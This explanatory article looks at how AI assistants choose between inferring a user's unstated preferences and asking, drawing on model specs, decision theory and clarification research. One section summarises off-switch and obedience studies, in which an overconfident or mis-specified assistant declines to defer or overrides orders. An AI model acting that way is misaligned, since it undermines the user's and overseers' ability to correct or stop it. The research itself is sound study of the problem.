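# When an AI assistant should infer a user's unstated preference and when it should ask

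## What requests leave unsaid and how an assistant can respond

An AI assistant is a program that carries out requests people make in ordinary language. It answers questions, writes and edits text, and increasingly does things on a computer, such as buying tickets or sending messages. Most requests are underspecified, meaning they leave open something that affects which response would suit the user. The assistant can infer what the user would want (imputation), or it can find out by asking or by showing examples (elicitation). Inference is fast but sometimes wrong. Asking is usually more reliable, but it takes the user's time, and answering ten questions about a small task can be as much work as doing it.

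Suppose a user types "Book me a flight to London for the conference." A colleague at the next desk would probably find nothing missing. An assistant that has to produce an actual ticket needs to settle, one way or another:

- which conference, and on what dates it runs
- which London (there is one in Ontario, with its own airport) and, if the English one, which of its airports
- where the user is flying from, and whether they want a return ticket
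- whether to arrive the day before or on the morning of the first session, and whether to stay on afterwards
- how much the ticket may cost, who is paying, and what the employer's travel policy allows
- cabin, seat, luggage, airline, direct or with a change, refundable or not
- whether "book" means buy the ticket now or come back with something to approve

A user who spelled out all of this would have done most of the work of booking.

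### Why people leave things out

The philosopher Paul Grice's 1975 essay "Logic and Conversation" gave the standard account of one reason requests leave things unsaid. Grice argued that people in conversation cooperate and expect each other to give as much information as the purpose of the exchange requires and no more. If someone in Manchester asked a colleague to book a flight to "London, the capital of England", the colleague would wonder what the extra words were for. Speakers normally leave out the obvious, and a listener who knows the speaker fills it in.

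It is hard to decide what counts as obvious. "Grounding in Communication" (1991), by the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan, uses the term common ground for the knowledge and beliefs that people in a conversation share and know that they share. Speakers build and check it as they talk. A listener might nod, repeat a name or look blank, and the speaker rephrases if needed. Clark and Brennan argue that people aim for understanding that is good enough for their purpose, with as little joint effort as possible, and that the medium changes how much effort this takes. Raising an eyebrow in person takes almost no effort, but the nearest equivalent in a typed exchange is a written question, which the user has to read and answer.

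Users can also misjudge what common ground they share with an AI assistant. A user who mentioned the conference last week may assume that the assistant still has that information. OpenAI (2025) acknowledges in the Model Spec, its public rulebook for how its models should behave, that ChatGPT shortens very long conversations to the newest and most relevant parts, and that the user may not know which parts the model can still see.

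Some omissions have little to do with shared knowledge. People have many weak preferences that are not worth mentioning. A user might slightly prefer an aisle seat but be happy without one. Silence is some evidence that a preference is weak, since a user who would strongly object to a middle seat is more likely to say so, but only if they realize the assistant might pick one. Users may also not have formed a preference yet, such as when they never consider staying for the weekend until they see that the Sunday flight costs £200 less than the Friday one.

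### Four kinds of gap

It helps to separate four cases, because a question settles some of them and not others.

| Gap | In the flight request | Can a question settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| An ambiguous word | "London" may mean the city in England or the one in Ontario | Yes. The user knows which one they meant |
| A missing fact | The dates of the conference | Yes, if the user knows them, though a calendar or the conference website may be quicker |
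| An unstated preference | The user would pay £100 more for a direct flight | Usually, if the user can put the preference into words |
| An unformed preference | Whether a free weekend is worth two more hotel nights | Not by itself. The user has to see the choice and think about it |

An assistant that asks for the conference dates when it has access to the user's calendar is making the user do work it could do itself. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to check the context and trusted outside sources first, such as the user's files or the web, and to ask the user only if they were still uncertain. That works well for facts and often for ambiguous words. If the calendar lists only one conference, for example, the assistant can tell which event and city the user means. It works less well for preferences, because past behaviour has more than one explanation. A user who changed planes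 on six earlier trips may like to save money, or may have had an employer who did.

When a user hasn't yet formed a preference, a direct question will normally get an answer, but the user may be making it up on the spot, and the form of the question can then influence it. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people who chose a safer bet over a riskier one often put a higher price on the riskier one when asked what each was worth. For the weekend in London, showing the user two priced itineraries side by side would probably help more than asking "How flexible are your dates?"

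An assistant cannot tell from a request alone whether the user has left a preference unstated or has not formed one. A user who asks for a flight without giving a departure time may have to take a child to school at 8:30, may not care, or may not have thought about it. If the assistant always assumes that such users do not care, it will sometimes book a 7 a.m. flight for a parent who has to do the school run.

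### The possible responses

The assistant can respond to a gap in roughly five ways.

- Guess silently. It buys a direct economy return from the user's home city and reports that the flight is booked.
- Guess and say so. It does the same work but announces the guess: "I've assumed you want to arrive the evening before." This is a stated assumption, and its purpose is to let the user correct it.
- Offer a draft or options. It finds three itineraries that differ in price and arrival time and lets the user pick.
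- Ask first. It puts a clarifying question to the user before doing anything else: "Is this the London in England or in Ontario?"
- Decline to act. It explains that it will not buy a ticket without, say, the name on the user's passport.

These responses differ mainly in when the user learns of the guess and what they can still do about it. If the assistant guesses silently, the user may not find out until they are at the airport. Stating the assumption alongside the receipt for a non-refundable ticket achieves little, because the user can no longer change the outcome. If the fare is on hold or the ticket can be cancelled for free, stating the assumption is nearly as good as asking and doesn't make the user wait. Whether people read and correct such statements is an empirical question. Declining can hurt the user despite seeming cautious, because the cheap seats may sell out during the delay.

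An assistant can also combine these responses. A sensible one might take the dates from the calendar, assume economy class and say so, put a fare on hold, and ask one question about the night before. OpenAI encouraged this in the 2025 Spec, telling its models to begin preliminary work while asking, where feasible.

### How developers make a language model, and what an agent is

Developers train the language model behind an assistant in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's numerical parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of each text in a very large collection. The model can then continue any document, but developers have not yet trained it to help anyone. Given the flight request, it might continue with the next line of an email between two colleagues. In post-training, developers adjust the same parameters further, using example conversations and judgements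 by people or other AI models about which responses are better. OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), the first draft of the rulebook, was meant to guide the researchers and data labellers who produce such judgements, and the company was also working on ways for models to learn from the text directly. Anthropic also trains its Claude models using a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution. Most of what a model can guess about travellers comes from pretraining, while how readily it stops to ask depends heavily on post-training.

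An agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as a browser, a file system or a payment account, as well as replying. The difference matters a good deal for underspecified requests. If a chatbot misreads the flight request, the user gets a useless paragraph and types a correction, whereas an agent may mistakenly buy the user a ticket to Ontario.

### What developers tell their models to do

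OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec tells models to "weigh the cost of incorrect assumptions against the inconvenience of asking the user". It puts no numbers on this comparison but does set a default. Unless a wrong assumption would cause too much trouble, or the task is too ambiguous or difficult with the information available, the model should usually "take a stab at fulfilling the request" and mention what further information would help. Rather than ask a trivial question, the model may do better to make an assumption that the user can correct. It should say what it is doing and carry on with steps that the request logically requires, but get confirmation for steps that go beyond what the request clearly implies. Under that rule, a request to book a flight probably covers paying for it, but does not cover reserving a hotel.

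OpenAI's worked examples show when it intended the model to assume and when to ask. If a user asks for popular colleges in Rochester, the model should assume the city in New York, answer, and offer to switch if the user meant another Rochester. If a user asks for the roster of "the Giants", it should ask which team or cover them all, unless it remembers that the user follows one of them. If a user wants help with a Valentine's card for their husband, it should ask about tone and memories first, because a generic card would be of little help. When a developer wants code translated and only code returned, the model should not ask anything, because a program may be reading the output. The Rochester and Giants examples seem slightly inconsistent, since a wrong roster would do about as little harm as a wrong list of colleges. OpenAI probably treats them differently because users are much more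 likely to mean one particular Rochester than any one team called the Giants, though it does not say so.

The 2025 text was stricter for agents. Before a task with real-world effects, OpenAI wanted the user and the model to agree on a "scope of autonomy" that covers what the agent may do, what it may spend, and when it must stop and check. In OpenAI's example, a user planning a business trip to London gives the dates, the departure airport, the area for the hotel and a saved travel account, and tells the assistant to book everything. The model answer is a short plan that includes non-stop flights, three hotel nights and a budget of $4,000, and the assistant asks for corrections and a go-ahead before it books. The user had not mentioned a budget or non-stop flights, so the plan states the assistant's assumptions and ends with a single question. The advice on clarifying questions was a guideline,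 which context alone can override, but neither users nor developers could switch off the rule about scope.

OpenAI told its models to assume, when a request was ambiguous, that the user's goals and preferences resemble those of "an average, reasonable human being", partly to avoid unnecessary questions. It also told them not to pursue goals that the user had neither stated nor logically implied. For instance, a model may advise someone on a quarrel with a colleague but must never message the colleague on its own initiative.

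OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argued that as models take more consequential actions, they need to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning that a model which follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users did not anticipate, while one which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" puts its own judgement in place of theirs. The model may raise something the user has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made.

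Under the new guidance on ambiguity, as Mowshowitz summarises it, an assistant should cover the plausible readings of a request where possible, seek clarification as needed, and offer safer alternatives. He found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and in practice. One change that affects agents is that users can now override the section on controlling side effects. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

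The largest addition to OpenAI's Model Spec concerns memory and context. Patrick Cornelißen sets out the main rules in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a KIberblick article for German IT professionals. When something is unclear or sensitive, or an action is costly, the model should disclose its assumption or ask rather than guess silently. OpenAI's example is an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user when a payee's bank details have changed. The model should keep what the user said separate from what it inferred, and an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. The model also should not turn a one-off request into a lasting preference. For example, if a user asked for an aisle seat in March because of a sore knee, the model should not assume they want one on a flight to London in October.

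Anthropic's 2026 constitution treats this as part of helpfulness. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret a request neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to background standards that the user never states. An assistant that read the flight request too literally might buy a one-way ticket because the user asked only for a flight to London, while one that read it too liberally might add a hotel and a theatre ticket. The background standards would include enough time to change planes, which hardly any traveller would think to request. Anthropic's text gives the model less procedure than OpenAI's and leaves more to judgement, which fits the contrast Mowshowitz draws between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character.

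These texts describe what the companies intend, and OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested how well models followed rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, have since been replaced. The study generated 20 test prompts for each rule and used language models to judge whether the responses complied. When each company's model judged its own responses against that company's rules, compliance was about 82% for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. Part of the shortfall came from the wording of the rules. One OpenAI rule on emergencies called for a disclaimer and generic advice, so the judges failed several models for explaining how to perform CPR.

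## The rule that weighs an answer against the cost of asking

OpenAI's instruction to weigh wrong assumptions against the inconvenience of asking is an informal version of a calculation from decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the idea in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard developed it in "Information Value Theory" (1966). The value of information is how much an answer is expected to improve the final result. An assistant should ask when this value exceeds the cost of asking.

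### Deriving the rule

The rule assumes that an assistant can list the things a user might want and give each a probability. It also assumes that the assistant has a number, called a utility, for how well each possible action would suit the user in each case.

1. For each action, average its utility over everything the user might want, weighted by probability. The highest average is the value of acting now.
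2. For each answer the user might give, revise the probabilities and find the best action again. This gives the value of acting after that answer.
3. Average these values over the possible answers, weighted by how likely each answer is.
4. Subtract the value of acting now. What remains is the value of information.
5. Ask if it exceeds the cost of asking, c.

Let b(θ) be the probability that the user wants θ, and U(θ, a) the utility of action a in that case. The value of acting now is V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ)U(θ, a). If answer y to question q has probability p(y) and changes the probabilities to b_y, the value of information is VoI(q) = Σ p(y)V(b_y) − V(b).

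The expected value of an answer, before subtracting the cost of asking, is never negative, because the assistant can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) restate the standard proof in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. The value is above zero only if at least one possible answer would change what the assistant does. If only one airline flies the route, asking about the user's favourite airline is worth nothing, however unsure the assistant is about it.

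### The flight with numbers

Suppose the assistant has found the city and dates of the conference in the user's calendar, and the only thing it still doesn't know is whether the user wants to arrive the evening before or on the morning the conference starts. The assistant estimates an 80% chance that the user prefers the evening before, so p = 0.8. The cost of asking one question is the unit of measurement, so c = 1. Booking the right flight loses nothing, booking the wrong one loses L, and the user's answer would show for certain which flight is right.

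If the assistant books now, it expects to lose (1 − p)L. If it asks, it will book the right flight and lose only c, the cost of the question. The answer is therefore worth (1 − p)L, and the assistant should ask if (1 − p)L > c.

| Ticket | Loss if wrong (L) | Value of the answer | What to do | Confidence needed to book without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free changes | 3 | 0.6 | Book | 0.67 |
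| Non-refundable | 40 | 8 | Ask | 0.975 |

Rearranging the inequality gives the last column. The assistant should book without asking when p is at least 1 − c/L. This threshold is 1 − 1/3 for the flexible ticket and 1 − 1/40 for the non-refundable one.

The confidence level below which the assistant should ask depends on the ratio of c to L, so a simpler rule with one fixed level can't suit both tickets. If the level were 0.9, an assistant with 80% confidence would ask about the flexible ticket, at a cost of 1, to reduce the expected loss by only 0.6. At 95% confidence, it would buy the non-refundable ticket without asking, although asking would reduce the expected loss by 2. Lowering the level to 0.7 would prevent the unnecessary question, but at 80% confidence the assistant would then buy the non-refundable ticket without asking, accepting an expected loss of 8 to avoid a cost of 1.

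The formula (1 − p)L assumes that both mistakes are equally bad. Suppose instead that a morning arrival would suit the user with 80% probability, but a user who needed to be there the evening before would lose 40 by arriving late. Booking an evening flight unnecessarily wastes a hotel night, which loses 3. Without asking, the assistant should book the evening flight, even though it is the less likely preference, because its expected loss is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, against 0.2 × 40 = 8 for the morning flight. Asking is therefore worth 2.4, which still justifies a question. Asking is worth less when the safe option has a smaller loss. If the spare hotel night lost only 1, the answer would be worth 0.8, and the assistant should book the evening flight without asking.

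Answers can also be wrong. A user who has not looked at the conference programme, for example, might answer correctly only 90% of the time. With the original numbers, asking then cuts the chance of a wrong ticket from 20% to 10%, and the answer is worth 4 for the non-refundable fare instead of 8. If the answer is right only 75% of the time, it is worth nothing, because the evening flight remains likelier, by 57% to 43%, even after the user says "morning", so neither answer would change the booking. If the assistant has to follow what the user says, as OpenAI's rule on explicit instructions would require, asking raises the chance of a wrong ticket from 20% to 25%. The proof that information never hurts assumes that the assistant is free to ignore it. This is a problem for preferences that users have not yet formed.

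### Two thresholds instead of one

When the user has not requested anything, the system must also consider leaving them alone. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read the email a user had just opened and offered to put a meeting in their calendar. A classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something.

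Horvitz started with a choice between acting and not acting. The user either wants the service or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. Let p be the probability that the user wants the service. Let B be the benefit of acting when they want it, and H the harm of acting when they do not, each compared with doing nothing. Acting is better when pB > (1 − p)H, which is when p is greater than H/(H + B). Horvitz then added the option of asking. A question usually bothers an uninterested user less than an unwanted action, such as opening a calendar window, but helps an interested user slightly less than doing the work at once.

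| | User wants to schedule | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

With these numbers, the program should do nothing below a probability of about 0.29, ask between 0.29 and 0.89, and act above 0.89. If questions annoy the user more, so that the utilities of asking fall to 0.6 and 0.5, asking is never the best choice, and the program should do nothing below 0.625 and act above it.

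Horvitz expected these thresholds to change with the situation. An unwanted window is worse for a user who is concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold for acting, while a large screen makes it less of a nuisance, which lowers the threshold. If the user is in a hurry, doing nothing becomes worse, so the program should act at lower probabilities. LookOut's users could set the utilities or set the two thresholds directly. When the program could not find an exact date in a message, it hedged by opening the calendar at the most relevant week and letting the user do the rest.

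A user who types "Book me a flight" wants something done, so doing nothing is rarely the best option. The remaining decision is where to set the threshold between asking and acting.

### Getting the numbers from a language model

LookOut needed one probability, but an assistant that uses the full rule on an open-ended request needs probabilities for many preferences, as well as predictions of how the user would answer questions it has not asked. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a language model estimate all of these as it works, with no extra training.

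1. The model gives a probability for each thing the user might want. For flights, it looks at the user's earlier choices and estimates how likely they are to care about each feature, such as price.
2. It proposes a few questions with a closed set of answers, such as yes or no.
3. For each thing the user might want, it predicts how such a user would answer. Weighting these predictions by the current probabilities gives the chance of each answer.
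4. The program adds each question and imagined answer to the conversation, has the model estimate the probabilities again, and works out the value of the best action.
5. It averages over the answers, then subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of the question. If the best question still comes out above zero, the assistant puts it to the user and repeats the process with the real answer.
6. When no question is worth its cost, or the assistant has used up its allowance of questions, it takes the best action.

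This is called one-step lookahead, because each calculation assumes that the assistant will act straight after the next answer.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both since replaced by newer models. In one task, the assistant guessed which of 100 animals the other player had in mind, for a reward of 1. In another, it chose among 15 diagnoses, using real conversations between doctors and patients, for a reward of 10. In a flight task, it saw a user's choices over five rounds and then had to pick the best of three new flights, each described by eight features. A shopping task used instructions with details removed, so "buy a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" became "buy a t-shirt", and GPT-4o scored the purchase against the originally intended product.

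The competing methods asked no questions, asked a fixed number, let the model decide when to stop asking, or asked until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The paper reports that its method matched or beat the best-tuned competitor in 18 of 20 conditions. With GPT-4.1 on the flight task, it earned the same reward as always asking four questions (0.36) but asked an average of 1.49. Asking no questions earned 0.17.

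Two example conversations show how the stakes affect when to stop asking. In the medical one, the assistant using a 0.9 confidence threshold stopped after nine questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome. Another question was still worth well over its cost of 0.05, so the value-of-information method continued to question 13 and correctly diagnosed constipation. In the animal game, the value-of-information method stopped after eight questions with the right answer, an alpaca, though the model was only 55% confident, while the threshold method went on to question 17.

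The count of 18 is slightly high. On the combined guessing tasks with GPT-4.1, when questions cost 0.01 each, the fixed schedule with the most questions scored 14.40 against 14.14 for the new method. On the shopping task, at a cost of 0.05, asking nothing scored 0.54 against 0.52. These differences are small, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash the method clearly lost on the guessing tasks when questions were expensive. At a cost of 0.10 it scored 1.38 against 2.28 for a tuned confidence threshold, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, when asking nothing would have scored 0. With accurate probabilities, the method should not do worse on average than asking nothing, because the rule only allows questions whose expected benefit exceeds their cost. The model probably overestimated how much its questions would help. The flight results for GPT-4.1 show the opposite error. At a true cost of 0.05, the version with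 the correct cost asked too little and scored 0.25, while the version set to assume 0.01 would have scored 0.28.

The paper's comparison with confidence thresholds is still its most useful part. A threshold tuned to a particular task and cost of asking sometimes did about as well, but the best setting varied between cases, as we would expect from the flight example. An assistant that handles all kinds of requests can't be retuned for each one.

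### When the user can correct the result

Dong and colleagues assume the exchange ends when the assistant acts, but a user who gets the wrong thing often says so. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues account for this in their method, REVOIR, in which the assistant compares asking now with acting now and possibly being corrected. In the flight example, suppose that correcting a booking costs the user k and leaves them with the right ticket. Acting first then has an expected cost of (1 − p)k, while asking always costs c. At 80% confidence (p = 0.8), asking is better only if a correction is more than five times as troublesome as a question.

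REVOIR uses a short, weighted list of plain-language descriptions of what the user might want. It uses five descriptions on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions. It simulates the user's answers and corrections, scores possible responses against each description, and asks only if asking has a higher estimated value than answering. The researchers tested it with Llama 3.1 models and GPT-5.4-mini, and did further runs with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5.

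REVOIR was compared with information gain, a common method that chooses questions by how much they reduce uncertainty about what the user wants. This method tends to ask too much, because reducing uncertainty is only useful if it improves the response. With GPT-5.4-mini, methods based on reducing uncertainty came close to REVOIR's accuracy but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. When users could correct answers, REVOIR with Llama 3.1 8B relied on those corrections and needed fewer clarifications in total than the other methods. At its best, the information-gain version scored slightly higher than REVOIR for correctness (0.58 against 0.57), but it needed 6.9 questions and corrections per conversation, compared with REVOIR's 3.6.

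The other test was ADAPT, a simulated kitchen where the assistant prepares meals for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR with Llama 3.1 70B satisfied 56–59% of preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions on this task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat a method that always asked by about six percentage points, which suggests that much of its advantage came from using the answers better.

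When the researchers gave GPT-5.4-mini more reasoning effort without the explicit calculation, it asked for very few clarifications, and its accuracy rose only slightly and unevenly. It seems to have used the extra effort to compose an answer rather than to check whether it had understood the question.

### Setting an error rate instead of a cost

Robotics researchers had earlier tried to avoid having to put a number on how bad a mistake is. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method in which the user chooses how often the robot must succeed. A language model lists four possible next steps plus "an option not listed here" and gives each a confidence score. The researchers first run it on a few hundred example situations where they know the right step. If the user chose 85%, they set the cutoff so that the right step passes it in 85% of those examples.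 In a new situation, the robot keeps every option above the cutoff. It acts if only one remains and asks the person to choose if there are several.

This technique, conformal prediction, works even when the model's confidence scores are poor. As long as new situations resemble the examples and the person answers truthfully, the options will include the right step at least about 85% of the time. On kitchen tasks with PaLM-2L, a Google model from 2023, the robot asked for help in 67% of cases, while a simpler method with the same planning success asked in 81%. GPT-3.5 tended to favour options D and E regardless of their content, but KnowNo still met the target by asking more often, in 86% of cases.

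KnowNo doesn't account for how bad each error would be. If someone asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a metal bowl on the counter, a wrong guess could start a fire, but it lowers the success rate no more than putting a drink in the wrong place. A user could set a stricter target for the microwave, but this amounts to judging c and L by hand. The guarantee is also an average over situations, so a robot could meet its target while repeatedly failing the same few people.

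### Why an unsure assistant gains by deferring

Researchers have used the same reasoning to argue that an AI system should accept being stopped. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes what researchers now call an assistance game, in which a person and a robot share one reward but only the person knows what it depends on. Both do well only if the robot learns what the person wants, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot to learn. REVOIR uses a conversational version of this game.

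*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) emphasises that what a robot can learn from a person's action depends on what the person would have done if they had wanted something else. The same is true of what an assistant can learn from a user's silence.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, giving a person the chance to switch it off. Suppose the right flight is worth 10 to the user and the wrong one −30, a difference of 40 as before, and the assistant is 80% sure it has the right one. Buying the ticket at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant proposes the ticket and the user approves only the right one, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8, which is 6 more than buying at once. Asking about arrival time would gain 8, because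 the answer would identify the right flight, while a veto only prevents the wrong purchase.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always judges correctly, waiting for that person's decision is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The decision gives the robot information about the action's value. However, the game assumes that waiting has no downside, so for an everyday assistant the gain still has to outweigh the burden of interrupting the user.

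The result weakens when the person makes mistakes. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where the car should not offer the child an off switch. Suppose the user wrongly approves or rejects a ticket with probability e. At 80% confidence, the assistant gains by deferring as long as e is below 43%, but at 98% confidence the limit is about 6%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues generalise this to a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from deferring is σ²R − |μ|C, where R measures how strongly the person's approval follows the action's true value, and C is the chance that they overrule the robot's best guess. Deferring is therefore more worthwhile when the robot is more uncertain and the person is more reliable.

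Under the same formula, an overconfident assistant can fail to defer when it should. Suppose an assistant is 98% sure but right only 80% of the time, and its user errs one time in ten. It calculates that deferring would lose 0.44, so it buys the ticket, when deferring would actually have gained 4.6. But an assistant made as unsure as possible would defer constantly and achieve little. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had.

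Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) found in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that when people give imperfect orders, a robot that infers their preferences and acts on them can do better than one that always obeys, provided it has the right model of what people care about. If the model leaves something out, the robot becomes too disobedient. For example, an assistant whose model of travellers includes only price and time would treat a user's request for a long stopover in Paris as a mistake, even if she wanted to see her sister there. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient. Milli and colleagues recommend that designers err on the side of obedience while their models of people remain imperfect.

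*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops another assumption, that the person knows everything the AI system knows. Even if the person is perfectly rational, the best joint strategy then sometimes has the system act without deferring, and limited communication can make it defer less. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) points out that a system might not value learning, or might doubt that the person's response will reveal their actual preferences. The user whose answers are right only 75% of the time is a small example of the second problem. So uncertainty gives an assistant a reason to defer, but anyone who needs it to stop reliably should probably not depend on that reason alone.

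### Where the calculation breaks down

One-step lookahead misses questions that are useful only together. Suppose the user will want to stay in London until Sunday only if they are free that weekend and their employer allows a later return. The assistant thinks each condition has an independent 50% chance of being true, so there is a 25% chance that the user wants the Sunday flight. Booking the wrong return flight loses 40, so booking Friday has an expected loss of 10.

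If the assistant asks only whether the weekend is free, a "no" confirms Friday, and a "yes" leaves the two flights equally likely. The expected loss is 0 in half of cases and 20 in the other half, so the average is still 10. The question therefore appears to be worth nothing, as does the one about the employer, and an assistant that considers only one question at a time asks neither. But asking one and then the other only if needed would remove the whole loss of 10 with an average of 1.5 questions.

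Looking further ahead would fix this, but the number of possible conversations grows very quickly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't look far enough ahead and call for efficient ways to plan several steps. Sometimes a better question is enough. For example, "Which day do you want to come back?" covers both conditions, unless the user has to check the employer's policy first.

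A harder problem is that every number in the rule is an estimate. The probabilities depend on what the model has learned about people, and Dong and colleagues found them reasonably accurate for animals but less accurate for medical diagnoses. They set a fixed cost per question, although a tenth question may annoy a user much more than the first. In its question-answering test, REVOIR bases the cost on the number of words and sets it to zero for messages within a budget. It has been tested only with simulated users, whose decisions to accept or reject an answer agreed with human judgements in 72 of 89 cases.

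Even L is easy to get wrong. Free changes help only if the user notices the mistake in time. If nine users in ten would notice and lose 3, and the tenth would miss the conference opening and lose 40, L averages 6.7. At 80% confidence, the answer is then worth 1.34, and the assistant should ask about a ticket it would otherwise have booked without asking.

Overconfidence can hurt the user more than underconfidence. If an assistant is actually 98% likely to be right about the non-refundable ticket but estimates 80%, it asks an unnecessary question and the user loses 0.2 on average. If it is 80% likely to be right but estimates 98%, it values the answer at 0.8, buys the ticket, and the user loses 7 on average. An assistant should therefore lean towards asking when a mistake would do a lot of harm and it doubts its own estimate.

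## What a pretrained model knows about people's preferences

The value of a question depends on the probabilities an assistant starts with. In the flight example, the assistant gave an evening arrival an 80% chance before the user mentioned arrival times. Researchers call these probabilities a prior, and a language model starts each request with a prior on almost everything.

There is a strong case for relying on a pretrained model's knowledge of people's preferences. Nearly every traveller wants a plane that lands before the conference starts, a ticket in the name on their passport, and enough time to change planes, so asking about any of these has almost no value. An assistant that gets hundreds of such preferences right without asking saves the user from having to think of them. It might not even need to ask about the arrival time, if it could predict the user's answer about as reliably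 as the user would give it.

### Where a guess comes from

Most of a model's prior about people's preferences comes from pretraining, because knowing what travellers tend to like and hate helps it predict the next words of trip reports, hotel reviews and complaints to airlines. Models fall back on this knowledge when a request is vague. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from questions to three research agents (DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 with search tools). The agents then took fewer of their search terms from the user's question and more from what they had learned in training.

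Post-training adds habits, such as opening with a short summary. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi et al., 2025) suggests that these habits are why models are good at guessing how people want an answer laid out. But the habits come from what raters rewarded, not from knowledge about the user, and post-training may even make a model worse at predicting people. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) cites a benchmark called Psych-201, on which post-training made several families of models match human behaviour less closely.

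The other two sources are specific to the user. One is the state of their files and surroundings, and the other is their history, including anything the assistant has saved in its memory.

### Evidence in the user's surroundings

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot whose user, Alice, tells it to go to a purple door. A vase stands in the way, and Alice forgets to mention that the robot should not break it. But she has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. If she did not care about it, she would probably have knocked it over by now, so the robot should go around it.

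The robot compares possible preferences by how likely the room it sees would be under each one. For a preference θ and the room's present state s₀, that likelihood is p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), where the sum covers every past τ that could have ended in s₀.

Suppose the robot starts with a 50% chance that Alice cares about the vase. If she cares, she never breaks it. If she doesn't, she has a 20% chance of breaking it each time she crosses the room. After ten crossings, the vase is certain to be intact if she cares, and has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, probability of being intact if she doesn't. If the robot sees that the vase is intact, the chance that she cares rises to 1/(1 + 0.11), or about 90%. After a single crossing, it would be 56%.

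By the same calculation, the method fails if the vase stands where Alice never walks. The vase would be intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learns nothing. In one of the tests by Shah and colleagues, the robot broke a vase like this on its way to the door. In another, a battery was missing from the shelf and a toy train was running. The program correctly inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, but also inferred that she disliked batteries, because either preference would explain the scene.

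These were small simulated rooms, and the researchers gave the program a full description of how each one worked. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) extended the idea to simulated robots by working backwards from the present state, but concluded that such evidence can't completely replace being told. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the state of a room as a choice people have made. If a room has a paved path and a spotless carpet, people have presumably been avoiding the carpet.

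An agent working on someone's computer can reason in the same way. Suppose a user asks it to free up disk space. If the user has copied a folder of scanned letters across three successive laptops, they almost certainly want to keep it. Like the vase in the far corner, a folder that an installer created and the user has never opened may have survived only because nobody noticed it. Shah and colleagues suggest that when an inferred preference conflicts with an instruction, the robot could point out the conflict and ask.

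### How often models supply what a prompt omits

Yang and colleagues measured how much a model can fill in from training alone. They drew up 20 requirements for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, describing products for a shop and explaining computer code. Some requirements came from prompts that developers had published, and a language model suggested the others by brainstorming or looking for faults in sample answers. The researchers kept those that at least one of three human annotators thought important.

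Each test prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements and omitted the other ten. Automatic checkers checked the responses against all 20, and a human reviewer agreed with 95.6% of a sample of the results. The main test used Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, all since replaced. An omitted requirement counted as guessed if a model met it in at least 98% of its responses to a prompt.

| Kind of requirement | Guessed when omitted |
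|---|---|
| Format, such as a summary at the start | 70.7% |
| Taken from developers' existing prompts | 65.2% |
| Applies to every request | 53.2% |
| All requirements | 41.1% |
| Style | 32.0% |
| Applies only in some cases | 22.9% |
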